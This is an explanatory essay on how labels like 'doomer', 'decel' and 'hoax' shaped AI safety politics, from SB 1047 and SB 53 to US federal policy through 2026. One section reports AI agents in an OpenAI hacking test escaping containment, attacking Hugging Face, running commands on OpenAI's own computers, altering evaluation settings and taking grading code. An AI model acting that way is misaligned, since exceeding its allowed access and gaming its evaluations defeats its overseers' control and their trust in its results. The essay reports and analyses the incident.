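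The founders of e/acc explained the name in an online conversation with Marc Andreessen in early 2023, recorded in an informal transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). Effective altruism was popular, Jezos said, so "we decided to troll them a bit". Bayeslord called e/acc "a joke label" and thought that leaving its ideas vague had made them harder to attack. Jezos also had a serious motive, which was to spread optimism as a "memetic warfare weapon" against what he called the "decel psyop". He said that talented friends had become depressed about the future after reading predictions of AI doom, and that he had heard of suicides.

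In the same conversation, Jezos said that slowing technology and seeking control "are the same goal". "Decel" therefore accused the other side of wanting power as well as wanting to slow down. As evidence, Bayeslord cited a 2019 paper by Nick Bostrom, which he took to recommend worldwide surveillance and a world government. Bostrom had argued that such measures might be the only protection if some invention made mass destruction easy, but he did not conclude that governments should adopt them. Fear of concentrated power is reasonable, and Buterin shares it, but someone can want safety tests for a few large models without wanting to run society.

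### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) gave these ideas a much larger audience that October. Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, listed Jezos and bayeslord first among the movement's "patron saints". He argues that technology is the only lasting source of economic growth, and that inventors keep about 2% of the value they create while everyone else gets the rest. He writes that markets have raised living standards for centuries "despite continuous howling from Communists and Luddites". He calls AI a universal problem solver and writes that slowing it will cause deaths. He considers deaths "a form of murder" if AI could have prevented them but someone stopped that AI from existing.

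Near the end he lists the enemies, which he says are bad ideas and not bad people. He describes a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology and life, under names including "existential risk", "tech ethics", "sustainability", "trust and safety" and "risk management". The list covers the concerns of both the AI safety and the AI ethics camps, but he does not examine the arguments of either. Instead he says that people who hold such ideas suffer from resentment and bitterness and need help to escape.

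Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) observes that Andreessen would have had a powerful argument if he had stopped after the passage on medicine. He evidently kept his access to lawmakers despite the manifesto's list of enemies. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that he was scheduled to attend an AI forum held by Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, eight days after the manifesto appeared. An investor of his standing would probably have been invited anyway.

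### The case against delay

The argument Axios admired begins with the roughly 60 million people who die every year. If AI will help to cure cancer or prevent car crashes, some people will die in each year of delay who would otherwise have lived. Nobody can name them, so they have no lobby. Officials rarely get blamed for blocking a useful technology, but they do get blamed for approving a harmful one. Regulators may therefore be too cautious even when they are honest and careful.

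Nuclear power is the usual precedent. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who once led the Google Brain research team, argues that exaggerated fears held back reactors and that air pollution from other fuels then killed millions of people. That death toll is plausible. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that the reactors countries did build had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution. It is less certain how many more reactors countries would have built without the fear, since the industry also had other problems.

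Rules can also protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. A safety audit costs about the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a billion, so it burdens small companies more. Ng accuses large AI companies of exaggerating danger to block free, openly published models that compete with their own. He also warns that one badly drafted state law could hold back developers in all fifty states, and he supports a White House proposal for federal rules that would override such laws.

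Ng is more careful than Andreessen about people who disagree with him. He respects anyone who sincerely fears extinction, and he takes AI warfare, lost jobs and harm to children seriously. But he also writes of "doomsayers" and an "anti-AI coalition" that spreads propaganda. As evidence, he cites a British group's large study of which messages turn the public against AI, which found that warnings of extinction mostly failed, while messages about war and the environment worked better. Ng takes this as a sign that campaigners will say whatever works. Some may, but political campaigns of every kind test their messages, and whether a message persuades the public has no bearing on whether the danger is real. The study also doesn't support his statement that "our community beat it back", since people may have found talk of extinction unpersuasive without help from Ng's side.

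### Weighing a year's delay

The harm caused by delay is an argument because one can put numbers into it and see when it holds. Every number in the following example is invented except the world's population of about 8 billion.

Suppose that delaying advanced AI by a year would cause 1 million deaths because cures would arrive a year late, but would also give researchers time to reduce the chance of human extinction from 5% to 4.9%. That reduction is one in a thousand, so in a population of 8 billion the delay would prevent 8 million deaths on average, compared with the 1 million it would cause.

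The result depends heavily on the inputs:

| Invented case | Deaths caused by a year's delay | Change in the chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths prevented | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay buys useful safety research | 1 million | −0.1 points | 8 million | 7 million lives saved |
| Delay buys almost nothing | 1 million | −0.001 points | 80,000 | 920,000 lives lost |
| AI medicine is far more powerful | 20 million | −0.1 points | 8 million | 12 million lives lost |
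| A more reckless developer takes the lead | 1 million | +0.1 points | −8 million | 9 million lives lost |

If the delay leads to 1 million deaths, it is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 8,000. Andreessen's claim that any slowdown leads to deaths accounts for the lives lost but not for the reduction in risk. Someone who proposes a delay needs to give reasons to think that a year would reduce the risk by enough. People can also dispute the method. Counting future generations would justify a delay for a much smaller reduction in risk, while a reader who distrusts guesses about tiny probabilities will want better evidence before accepting any real loss.

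Calling the person who proposed the delay a doomer, or the person who opposed it reckless, does not change any number in the table.

SB 1047 did not impose a year's delay. If its tests and paperwork had held up new models by two weeks, the same invented death rate would mean about 38,000 deaths from the delay, and the bill would have been worthwhile if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than about 1 in 200,000. Its opponents could answer that it would have slowed progress by much more than two weeks, and many of their objections were about that.

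### What the bill required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety, Economic Security California and Encode, formerly Encode Justice, sponsored it. In its final form, the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as the creation of a biological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on infrastructure that killed many people or caused at least $500 million in damage.

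Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down fully, and write a safety protocol. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024) describes the underlying duty as "reasonable care", a familiar standard in American law. From 2026, the developer would have needed a yearly outside audit. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers, and it included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and small companies.

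The state attorney general would have enforced SB 1047. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for a later violation. *Guide to SB 1047*, by TheZvi, a blogger who supported the bill, explains that fines would have applied only when a developer's carelessness caused or materially enabled a critical harm. In other cases, the attorney general could ask a court to order the developer to comply.

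### Who opposed it, and in what words

The state Senate passed the first version of the bill 32 to 1 in May, before most of the industry's campaign. By August the opponents included Google, Meta, OpenAI, the open-source organisation Mozilla, and eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives. KQED reported that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, asked whether it would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry", which The Nation (2024) treated as a sign of panic.

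Some of the bill's opponents attacked its supporters. Fortune (2024) reported that Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, responded to a list of the bill's backers with ties to effective altruism by writing, "EA just doing EA things." The From the New World blog post *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* blamed "unscientific Doomer billionaires" who believed in human extinction and funded the Center for AI Safety.

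That post quotes an objection from Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, and offers to spell out what she had "implied far more carefully". Her letter to Wiener of 7 August, which House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published, makes the objection without the insult and expresses confidence in his good intentions. She made the distraction argument, writing that the bill was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected demonstrable ones such as discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs. She added that the tests the bill relied on did not yet exist, and that developers would stop publishing open models if the law held them responsible for how strangers used those models.

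Much of this was reasonable. The science of testing AI for dangerous abilities was immature in 2024, and even the final bill left the original developer responsible when someone else modified a model cheaply. Other parts are less convincing now, because the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 made a large cyberattack by AI much less hypothetical than when Lofgren wrote.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) also sent Wiener a formal letter, very different in tone from its co-founder's manifesto. The firm called his intentions laudable and based its objections on constitutional law, legal costs and the danger of vague wording. It objected that executives would have to describe uncertain risks under penalty of perjury, and that the bill covered modified models however little the modification cost. It also complained that Wiener had called its representatives fearmongers, so both sides engaged in name-calling.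 The firm said it managed investments in nearly 100 AI companies, which gave it a financial interest in the outcome but did not make its legal points wrong.

In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) told Lofgren that certain opponents "regularly dismiss bill supporters as 'doomers'" with science-fiction fears. He wrote that "Terminator" risks were not the bill's focus, and pointed instead to engineered pathogens and attacks on the electric grid, which also worried national security officials. He listed nine other California bills on issues such as deepfakes and discrimination, and noted that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed some or all of them. He also corrected a mistake about the bill's shutdown requirement, which would have applied only to copies that developers still controlled.

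Four days later, he amended the bill to remove the perjury penalty and a proposed new state agency. The final version made people who modified a model responsible for it only if they spent more than $10 million. These changes answered specific complaints, but the opposition continued. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) observed that the largest companies had said very little about the whistleblower protections. According to a critical reading in *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, OpenAI predicted harm to innovation in its letter without naming any provision that would cause it.

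### Was "doomer" accurate?

The label fitted some of the bill's supporters, such as the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had signed it. But the coalition was much wider. The sponsors' list in *SB 1047 was vetoed, but public commentary now can assist* includes the service workers', actors' and iron workers' unions, the National Organization for Women, and more than 120 employees of leading AI companies. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *In Support of SB 1047* that nobody had to be a "Yudkowskyan doomer" to support the bill. Amodei thought the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

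"Doomer" described the bill itself poorly, since the bill dealt with harms far smaller than extinction. "Decel" was not much more accurate, because the bill set no limit on how powerful a model could be and required no pause. A developer that could not make a model reasonably safe might still have had to hold it back.

Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* says that opponents also tried to present the bill as the work of "nanny-state Democrats trying to crush progress". Elon Musk's support made that description harder to defend, because he was neither a Democrat nor an opponent of building AI, and his own AI company would have had to obey the law.

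Public support for the bill seems to have depended a good deal on how its contents were described. When the California Chamber of Commerce told poll respondents that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it. When a poll for Economic Security California's parent organisation described safety tests to prevent disasters such as biological weapons, 78% of American voters were in favour. Neither question mentioned doomers. The polls sampled different populations, but the wording must explain much of the 50-point gap in support.

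### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended version by 30 to 9 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill regulated models based on their size. He argued that a small, specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security", while a large model doing something harmless would face strict rules. He wanted regulation to depend on where and for what purpose people used a system.

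| What opponents said | What Newsom wrote |
|---|---|
| Fears of catastrophe are baseless (From the New World) | He disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve" |
| The supporters are doomers or effective altruists (From the New World, Tan) | Nothing. He called the bill well-intentioned |
| The evidence and the tests are not good enough (Lofgren) | He agreed that rules must rest on "empirical evidence and science" |
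| The size threshold is arbitrary (Andreessen Horowitz) | He agreed, but worried that it would miss dangerous models, while the firm worried that it would catch too many start-ups |
| The bill will damage innovation (LeCun and others) | He agreed that it might |
| Publishers of open models will face liability (Lofgren, Andreessen Horowitz) | Nothing |
| Washington should handle this (Lofgren) | He thought that California might well have to act alone |

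In his veto message, Newsom adopted several of the opponents' arguments but rejected the belief behind the "doomer" label. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", which is close to what the people labeled doomers had been saying.

Newsom's veto message was a public defence of his decision, so he may have left out reasons that would embarrass him. He opened it by pointing out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which gave him an obvious economic reason to listen to them. Prominent members of his own party had also asked him to reject the bill. Wiener complained, in a post quoted by TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, that Newsom's message criticised the bill for not going far enough as well as for going too far. The law Newsom signed a year later supports the suspicion that his main stated objection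 was not decisive.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose workable rules. The group's leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. Its June 2025 report recommended public disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Wiener wrote much of this into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

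| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties on companies earning over $500 million a year |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harms | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it |
| Shutdown | Required for models the developer controls | Not required |
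| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million for each violation |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

SB 53 still selects models by the amount of computing used to train them, which Newsom had said would create a false sense of security. If that had been his main reason for vetoing SB 1047, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. The bills differ mainly in what companies have to do and how much they might have to pay. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the legislature passed it, and several large developers had already published safety plans of the kind it requires.

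Loss of control over AI, the concern the label "doomer" is meant to ridicule, also got into the law. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, and it lists a model "evading the control" of its developer or user as one of the causes. SB 1047 had not named loss of control so directly.

New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December, days after President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. As a condition of signing, she required the legislature to amend it to resemble California's law. The amendments dropped the ban on release and cut the maximum fine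 for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. They also required companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours, faster than California's usual 15 days.

In September 2026 Newsom signed two more bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set up a framework for independent audits of AI systems. They brought back, in another form, the outside scrutiny that SB 53 had left out.

### How much the labels explain

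Calling AI safety advocates "doomers" cannot explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 but signed a later bill in 2025. The label was at least as common in 2025, and by then officials in Washington were using it too. The later bill's lighter burden on companies explains the difference better, as do the expert report, a year of further progress in AI, and Congress's failure to act. Hochul's bargain in New York fits the same explanation, because she too accepted rules on catastrophic risk once the duties and fines had shrunk.

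Objections to the drafting of SB 1047 changed the bill. Wiener removed the perjury clause after opponents objected to it, and the final bill included a spending threshold after they objected to the treatment of modified models. No amendment could have addressed the charge that the supporters were doomers, because it was not about any provision. Lobbying and economic interest had fewer visible effects on the text, but opposition in the Senate grew from one vote to nine while the bill was getting weaker. Pressure from industry and senior Democrats is a likely reason, though some senators may have read the bill more closely the second time.

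A milder description, "hypothetical existential risks", probably did more damage than the insult. It was mild enough for eight members of Congress to sign a letter containing it, and Newsom could respectably contrast it with the "specific, known risks" in the bills he was signing that month. The description was also misleading, since the bill applied to disasters in which nearly everyone would survive. But it came with reasons about evidence and testing that readers could check.

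The labels may still have had effects that the votes do not show. Wiener used part of his reply to Lofgren to distance his bill from "Terminator", and without the labels he might have defended a stronger one. Talk of doomer billionaires could have turned start-up founders against the bill without their reading it. Testing either possibility would require private correspondence, or interviews with legislators and founders about why they took a side.

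## How the US government described AI risk warnings in 2025 and 2026

The federal government scrapped its rules for catastrophic AI risk while California and New York were debating theirs. Donald Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement that made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave a group of advisers 180 days to write a plan (Federal Register, 2025). The group included David Sacks, a technology investor and co-host of the *All-In* podcast, who was Trump's special adviser, or "czar", on AI and cryptocurrency.

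In 2025 and 2026, members of the administration and its advisers called warnings about AI hand-wringing, a panic, a ploy and a hoax. Their decisions were less consistently dismissive than their language.

### Safety becomes security

At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, Vice President Vance criticized "hand-wringing" about safety and told other governments that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Robert Atkinson of ITIF had used the same word about Musk and Hawking in 2016. The term makes concern sound like a nervous habit, whether or not the concern is justified.

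Vance also argued that strict rules would paralyse a promising technology and favour the companies that already led the market. When a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, he said, governments should ask whether the regulation would benefit the public or the incumbent. He added that not all safety concerns should be dismissed. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's closing declaration.

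Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute three days after the speech. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. But he kept the centre's agreements with AI companies and told it to continue testing models for "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Scott Wiener had cited several of those risks in defence of SB 1047.

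The AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, which Sacks helped write, called for fewer rules, faster construction of data centres and more exports of American technology. It also recommended research on how AI systems reach their decisions and how to keep them under control, which is much of what the AI safety camp works on. The plan justified this research by the needs of defence and intelligence, which require systems that behave predictably. Some of the safety camp's concerns therefore entered federal policy without being called AI safety, while work on bias and misinformation lost ground. The plan recommended removing references to misinformation and diversity from the government's guidance on AI risk.

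### Overriding state laws

The administration's allies in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI where the federal government had not. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a clause that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that developers might otherwise have to obey fifty different sets of rules.

The Senate deleted the clause on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Some senators joined the majority only once the clause was certain to fail, so the opposition was smaller than the margin suggests. Still, Republicans such as Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had fought it. She was concerned about children online and musicians whose voices AI can copy, and neither concern fits the label "doomer". If officials meant their vocabulary to make AI regulation look foolish, they did not persuade the president's own party in the Senate that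 summer.

A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed in the autumn. In an executive order on 11 December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money. But a president cannot cancel a state law by order, so SB 53 would remain in force unless a court or Congress decided otherwise.

### The order of June 2026

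In spring 2026, Anthropic's new Mythos model did more to change federal policy than any campaign had. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, reports that Sacks had helped build the original agenda on the premise that the overriding threat was China, not catastrophic risk. Mythos was the first serious challenge to that premise, and it alarmed the White House enough that officials considered checking the most capable models before release.

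Sacks had left his post as czar in March and now led the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, an outside panel, but he still had direct access to Trump. The first plan gave the government 90 days to review a model. Sacks and industry leaders objected that this was a very long time in the field and could let China catch up, and Trump weakened the plan.

The order Trump signed in June asks companies for less. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, reports that it asks them to give the government up to 30 days with a frontier model before release. Participation is voluntary, though heise online jokes in *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* that companies have been "voluntold". According to the same article, the National Security Agency (NSA), the federal cyber defence agency and the Treasury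 develop a secret benchmark, which the NSA uses to decide which models count as frontier models. Developers can ask in advance whether a model they are working on is likely to qualify.

In the White House's 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump still refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", but in the next paragraph he concedes that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". This was a limited policy response to warnings about AI risk, and administration officials had spent more than a year mocking the people who asked for one.

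### The break-in at Hugging Face

A month later, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack and had meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the outside world.

METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of the 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board joined the attack. They seemed to join mainly to learn how the evaluators scored the test, and less to steal the answers. OpenAI also disclosed that on 19 July five agents had built on the work of others to run commands on its own research computers, where they changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. The company called the break-in a "warning shot".

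The incident shows that loss of control is possible, but people can disagree about what it implies for later systems. A sceptic can point out that the agents were in a hacking test, so OpenAI had asked them to hack, though not to attack that target, and that the failure was one company's poor containment. Someone more worried can reply that OpenAI is among the world's best-resourced developers and had tried to contain the agents.

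### The alarm of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives", according to ABC7 New York's *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk* (2026). He added that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before the decade is over.

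On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) gives his two main reasons as AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI and the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a swarm like the one in that attack might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the essay. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and asked for a federal framework with consistent safety requirements. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called for decisive action to slow the pace.

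Trump wrote in response on Monday that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX", and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. He suggested that the same people had warned about climate change, which he also calls a hoax. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

The same day, Trump telephoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage in Los Angeles at a conference run by the *All-In* hosts. Huang put him on speaker, and Trump said, "The robots will not be taking over," according to *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (Scribner, 2026). Huang agreed with Trump's optimism but was more careful. He called predictions of the end of the world "not grounded in science", but he also praised Coxon's "great courage" and said a company should pause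 if it felt its own work was out of control. Huang had a great deal to lose from a slowdown. Nvidia's shares fell 3.4% that day, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone* (2026).

Trump's position was more complicated than the word "hoax" suggests. On Sunday he had told reporters that he would not downplay concerns about AI, but that it would do "more good than bad". KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe* reported that on Monday he also said the country already had the means to regulate and prosecute AI companies. He boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. The government had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models. Trump cannot consistently take credit for restraining a dangerous product and claim that the danger is invented, although he could still think extinction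 is far-fetched.

### The regulatory capture argument

Sacks, a presidential adviser outside the White House staff, had replied to Amodei and Altman over the weekend. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he told them to go ahead and slow down, since the two companies could simply promise each other not to make superintelligence. He objected to what he thought they wanted in return, which was an antitrust exemption and a government approval process that would replace product liability, the law that lets people sue over defective products.

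Regulatory capture is what happens when an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its classic form in 1971. He argued that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out, and his examples included limits on the weight of lorries, which protected railways, and licences that restrict entry to an occupation. For AI, the argument has three steps:

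1. If competitors agree to produce less or to improve their products more slowly, customers have nowhere else to go. That is why antitrust law normally forbids such agreements.
2. An approval process costs every developer time and money, and the largest can best afford it.
3. Official approval can protect a company in court. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal approval of a high-risk medical device blocks many lawsuits under state law from patients whom the device injures.

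This could all be true even if Amodei is sincere and doesn't dislike technology. In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" to describe how a sincere campaign can serve someone else's profits. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they sold alcohol illegally on Sundays. A company's leader can sincerely support a rule and also profit from it.

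Some writers on the left were also suspicious of the companies. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in a left-wing magazine, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they were spending money so fast, and asked why the government should not use existing laws. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thought Trump was a fool to reject regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Vance said it felt "a bit of a Trojan horse" when so many frontier companies begged for regulation. He had raised the same worry in Paris nineteen months earlier, so he did not invent it to deal with Coxon.

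The argument is a good reason to examine any proposal closely, but it only concerns who profits from a rule. A product can be dangerous even if its maker profits from saying so. The argument also applies better to some proposals than to others. Altman wrote that weekend that OpenAI could begin without waiting for an antitrust exemption or legislation, which weakens the claim that he was withholding safety measures to gain leverage. Legislators can also spare small companies the heaviest duties, as California did in SB 53, and can preserve the right to sue.

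Liability, Sacks's alternative, works well when a product injures some people and its maker can afford to compensate them. But a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the largest disasters, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Liability also deals with harm after it happens, whereas Amodei was asking for time beforehand.

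The theory of capture also applies to opponents of regulation, since an industry can capture a government by persuading it not to regulate. According to Basu, the science council that Sacks helps to lead includes Marc Andreessen, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks's fellow podcast host David Friedberg. These men have large interests in AI. Sacks has also endorsed a campaign fund of more than $100 million to promote Trump's AI agenda and punish candidates who want tougher rules. A politician who keeps quiet about AI risk may be more afraid of that fund than of being called a "doomer".

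### When the people warning build the technology

People who build advanced AI for a living are hard to label as anti-progress. ITIF faced this problem with Musk in 2016 and tried to solve it by conceding that he was not personally a Luddite. In September 2026, the administration and its allies mostly made other accusations instead.

| Description | Who used it | What it implies | How well it fitted |
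|---|---|---|---|
| An orchestrated "doomer" campaign | The *All-In* hosts | Pessimists organised the alarm | Well for some who expect catastrophe, poorly for everyone who wanted audits or incident rules |
| A "hoax" and a "conspiracy" | Trump | The people warning know there is no danger | Poorly, since OpenAI had reported its own agents' attack |
| A "panic" | Sacks | The fear is sincere but excessive | Possibly true of extinction within a few years, less so of cyberattacks |
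| A "cartel" or a "Trojan horse" | Sacks, Vance | The companies want rules that protect them | Plausible for the companies, not for critics who had left them |
| "Not grounded in science" | Huang | The predictions lack evidence | Fair to confident forecasts, unfair to the record of break-ins |

Only the first of these is an anti-progress label. The others are accusations that the people giving the warnings are lying, losing their nerve or seeking profit, and they conflict with one another. Sacks told CBS that the alarm was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Two days later, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) described him as calling it a ploy. Both could be true if companies were exploiting other people's fear. But Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that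 would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If the rules would ruin the companies, as Trump suggested, then Sacks was wrong that the companies wanted them for protection.

Coxon is the hardest case for the capture argument, because he gave up his job and accused his own employer, Anthropic, of gambling with people's lives. Sacks suggested that his resignation was "orchestrated". A company that wanted regulation might conceivably gain from a frightening resignation, but it would be strange for Anthropic to arrange such an accusation against itself. Showing that the resignation was orchestrated would require evidence of coordination, such as messages or payments, and its timing alone is not enough.

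Amodei and Altman's warnings gain credibility from their access to systems that outsiders cannot see, and Amodei was arguing for something that had just cost the industry's investors money. But both men kept developing the systems they were warning about, which makes their warnings less credible because they may not be as frightened as they say. Coxon said they believed their warnings and were behaving recklessly. Calling them doomers or Luddites does not help anyone decide whether they are overstating their fear or acting recklessly despite it.

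Labels that question people's motives may also make AI risk a partisan issue, which "Luddite" could not do. Basu reports that people inside AI laboratories feared this outcome, in which a warning about catastrophic risk would count as opposition to Trump. That would discourage Republicans who might otherwise want safeguards. The issue had not become fully partisan by mid-September, when members of both parties demanded information from OpenAI and opened investigations.

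### From "hoax" to a voluntary accord

Eight days after the telephone call, Trump told the United Nations that American documents would now call AI "super intelligence" and that he would encourage the technology instead of reining it in (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). He also rejected "globalist" control of it (Datoc, 2026, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*).

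On 29 September, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order for US agencies to call AI "super intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. The name was an odd choice if the aim was to calm the public, because the AI safety camp has used "superintelligence" since Bostrom's 2014 book for the kind of machine it fears most.

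On the same day, Trump met Musk, Huang, Zuckerberg, Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact*. The meeting produced an accord between companies. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) describes it as a voluntary framework for self-regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them.

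Amodei attended a presidential meeting about AI safety two weeks after Trump said the fears Amodei had voiced were a hoax, so the insult did not end his access. But the result was much closer to what Sacks wanted, since it left safety to developers and created no approval process. The administration had preferred voluntary measures since January 2025, and its June order already relied on them, so the result does not show that the insults had an effect.

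In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On 8 October, he posted that anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" is "THE ENEMY!", according to Novaknown's *Trump Made Big Tech's 'Super Intelligence' Pitch Official* (2026). The title of his own June order included the term "Artificial Intelligence".

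Trump does not appear to have withdrawn the word "hoax" by early December. By then, his position combined contemptuous language about catastrophe with voluntary testing of the strongest models, a voluntary accord and a senior group run by an intelligence chief. The testing suggests that his administration was not sure the whole danger was invented.

The midterm elections of November 2026 may explain some of the government's language. Data centres had become unpopular, and Novaknown mentions a poll in which 68% of respondents supported a bill to slow AI down. The president had tied much of his economic record to building AI, so he had reason both to attack the alarm about AI and to be seen responding to it.

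### What other authorities did that autumn

The Federal Trade Commission began looking into AI companies in the summer. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS reported that month, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later in October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

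A federal agency was thus investigating safety failures while the president was calling the larger fear a hoax. These positions were compatible because the commission was using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, which let it investigate whether companies had kept their promises without deciding whether AI might end the world. Officials may also have welcomed a way to put pressure on Anthropic, since the administration had been quarrelling with the company all year.

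California went further on 16 November, when it sued OpenAI. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2026). The allegation is unproven, but the lawsuit makes a court examine what OpenAI knew and did, and calling a risk a "hoax" is no defence there. The case will also test Sacks's belief that existing law can discipline AI companies.

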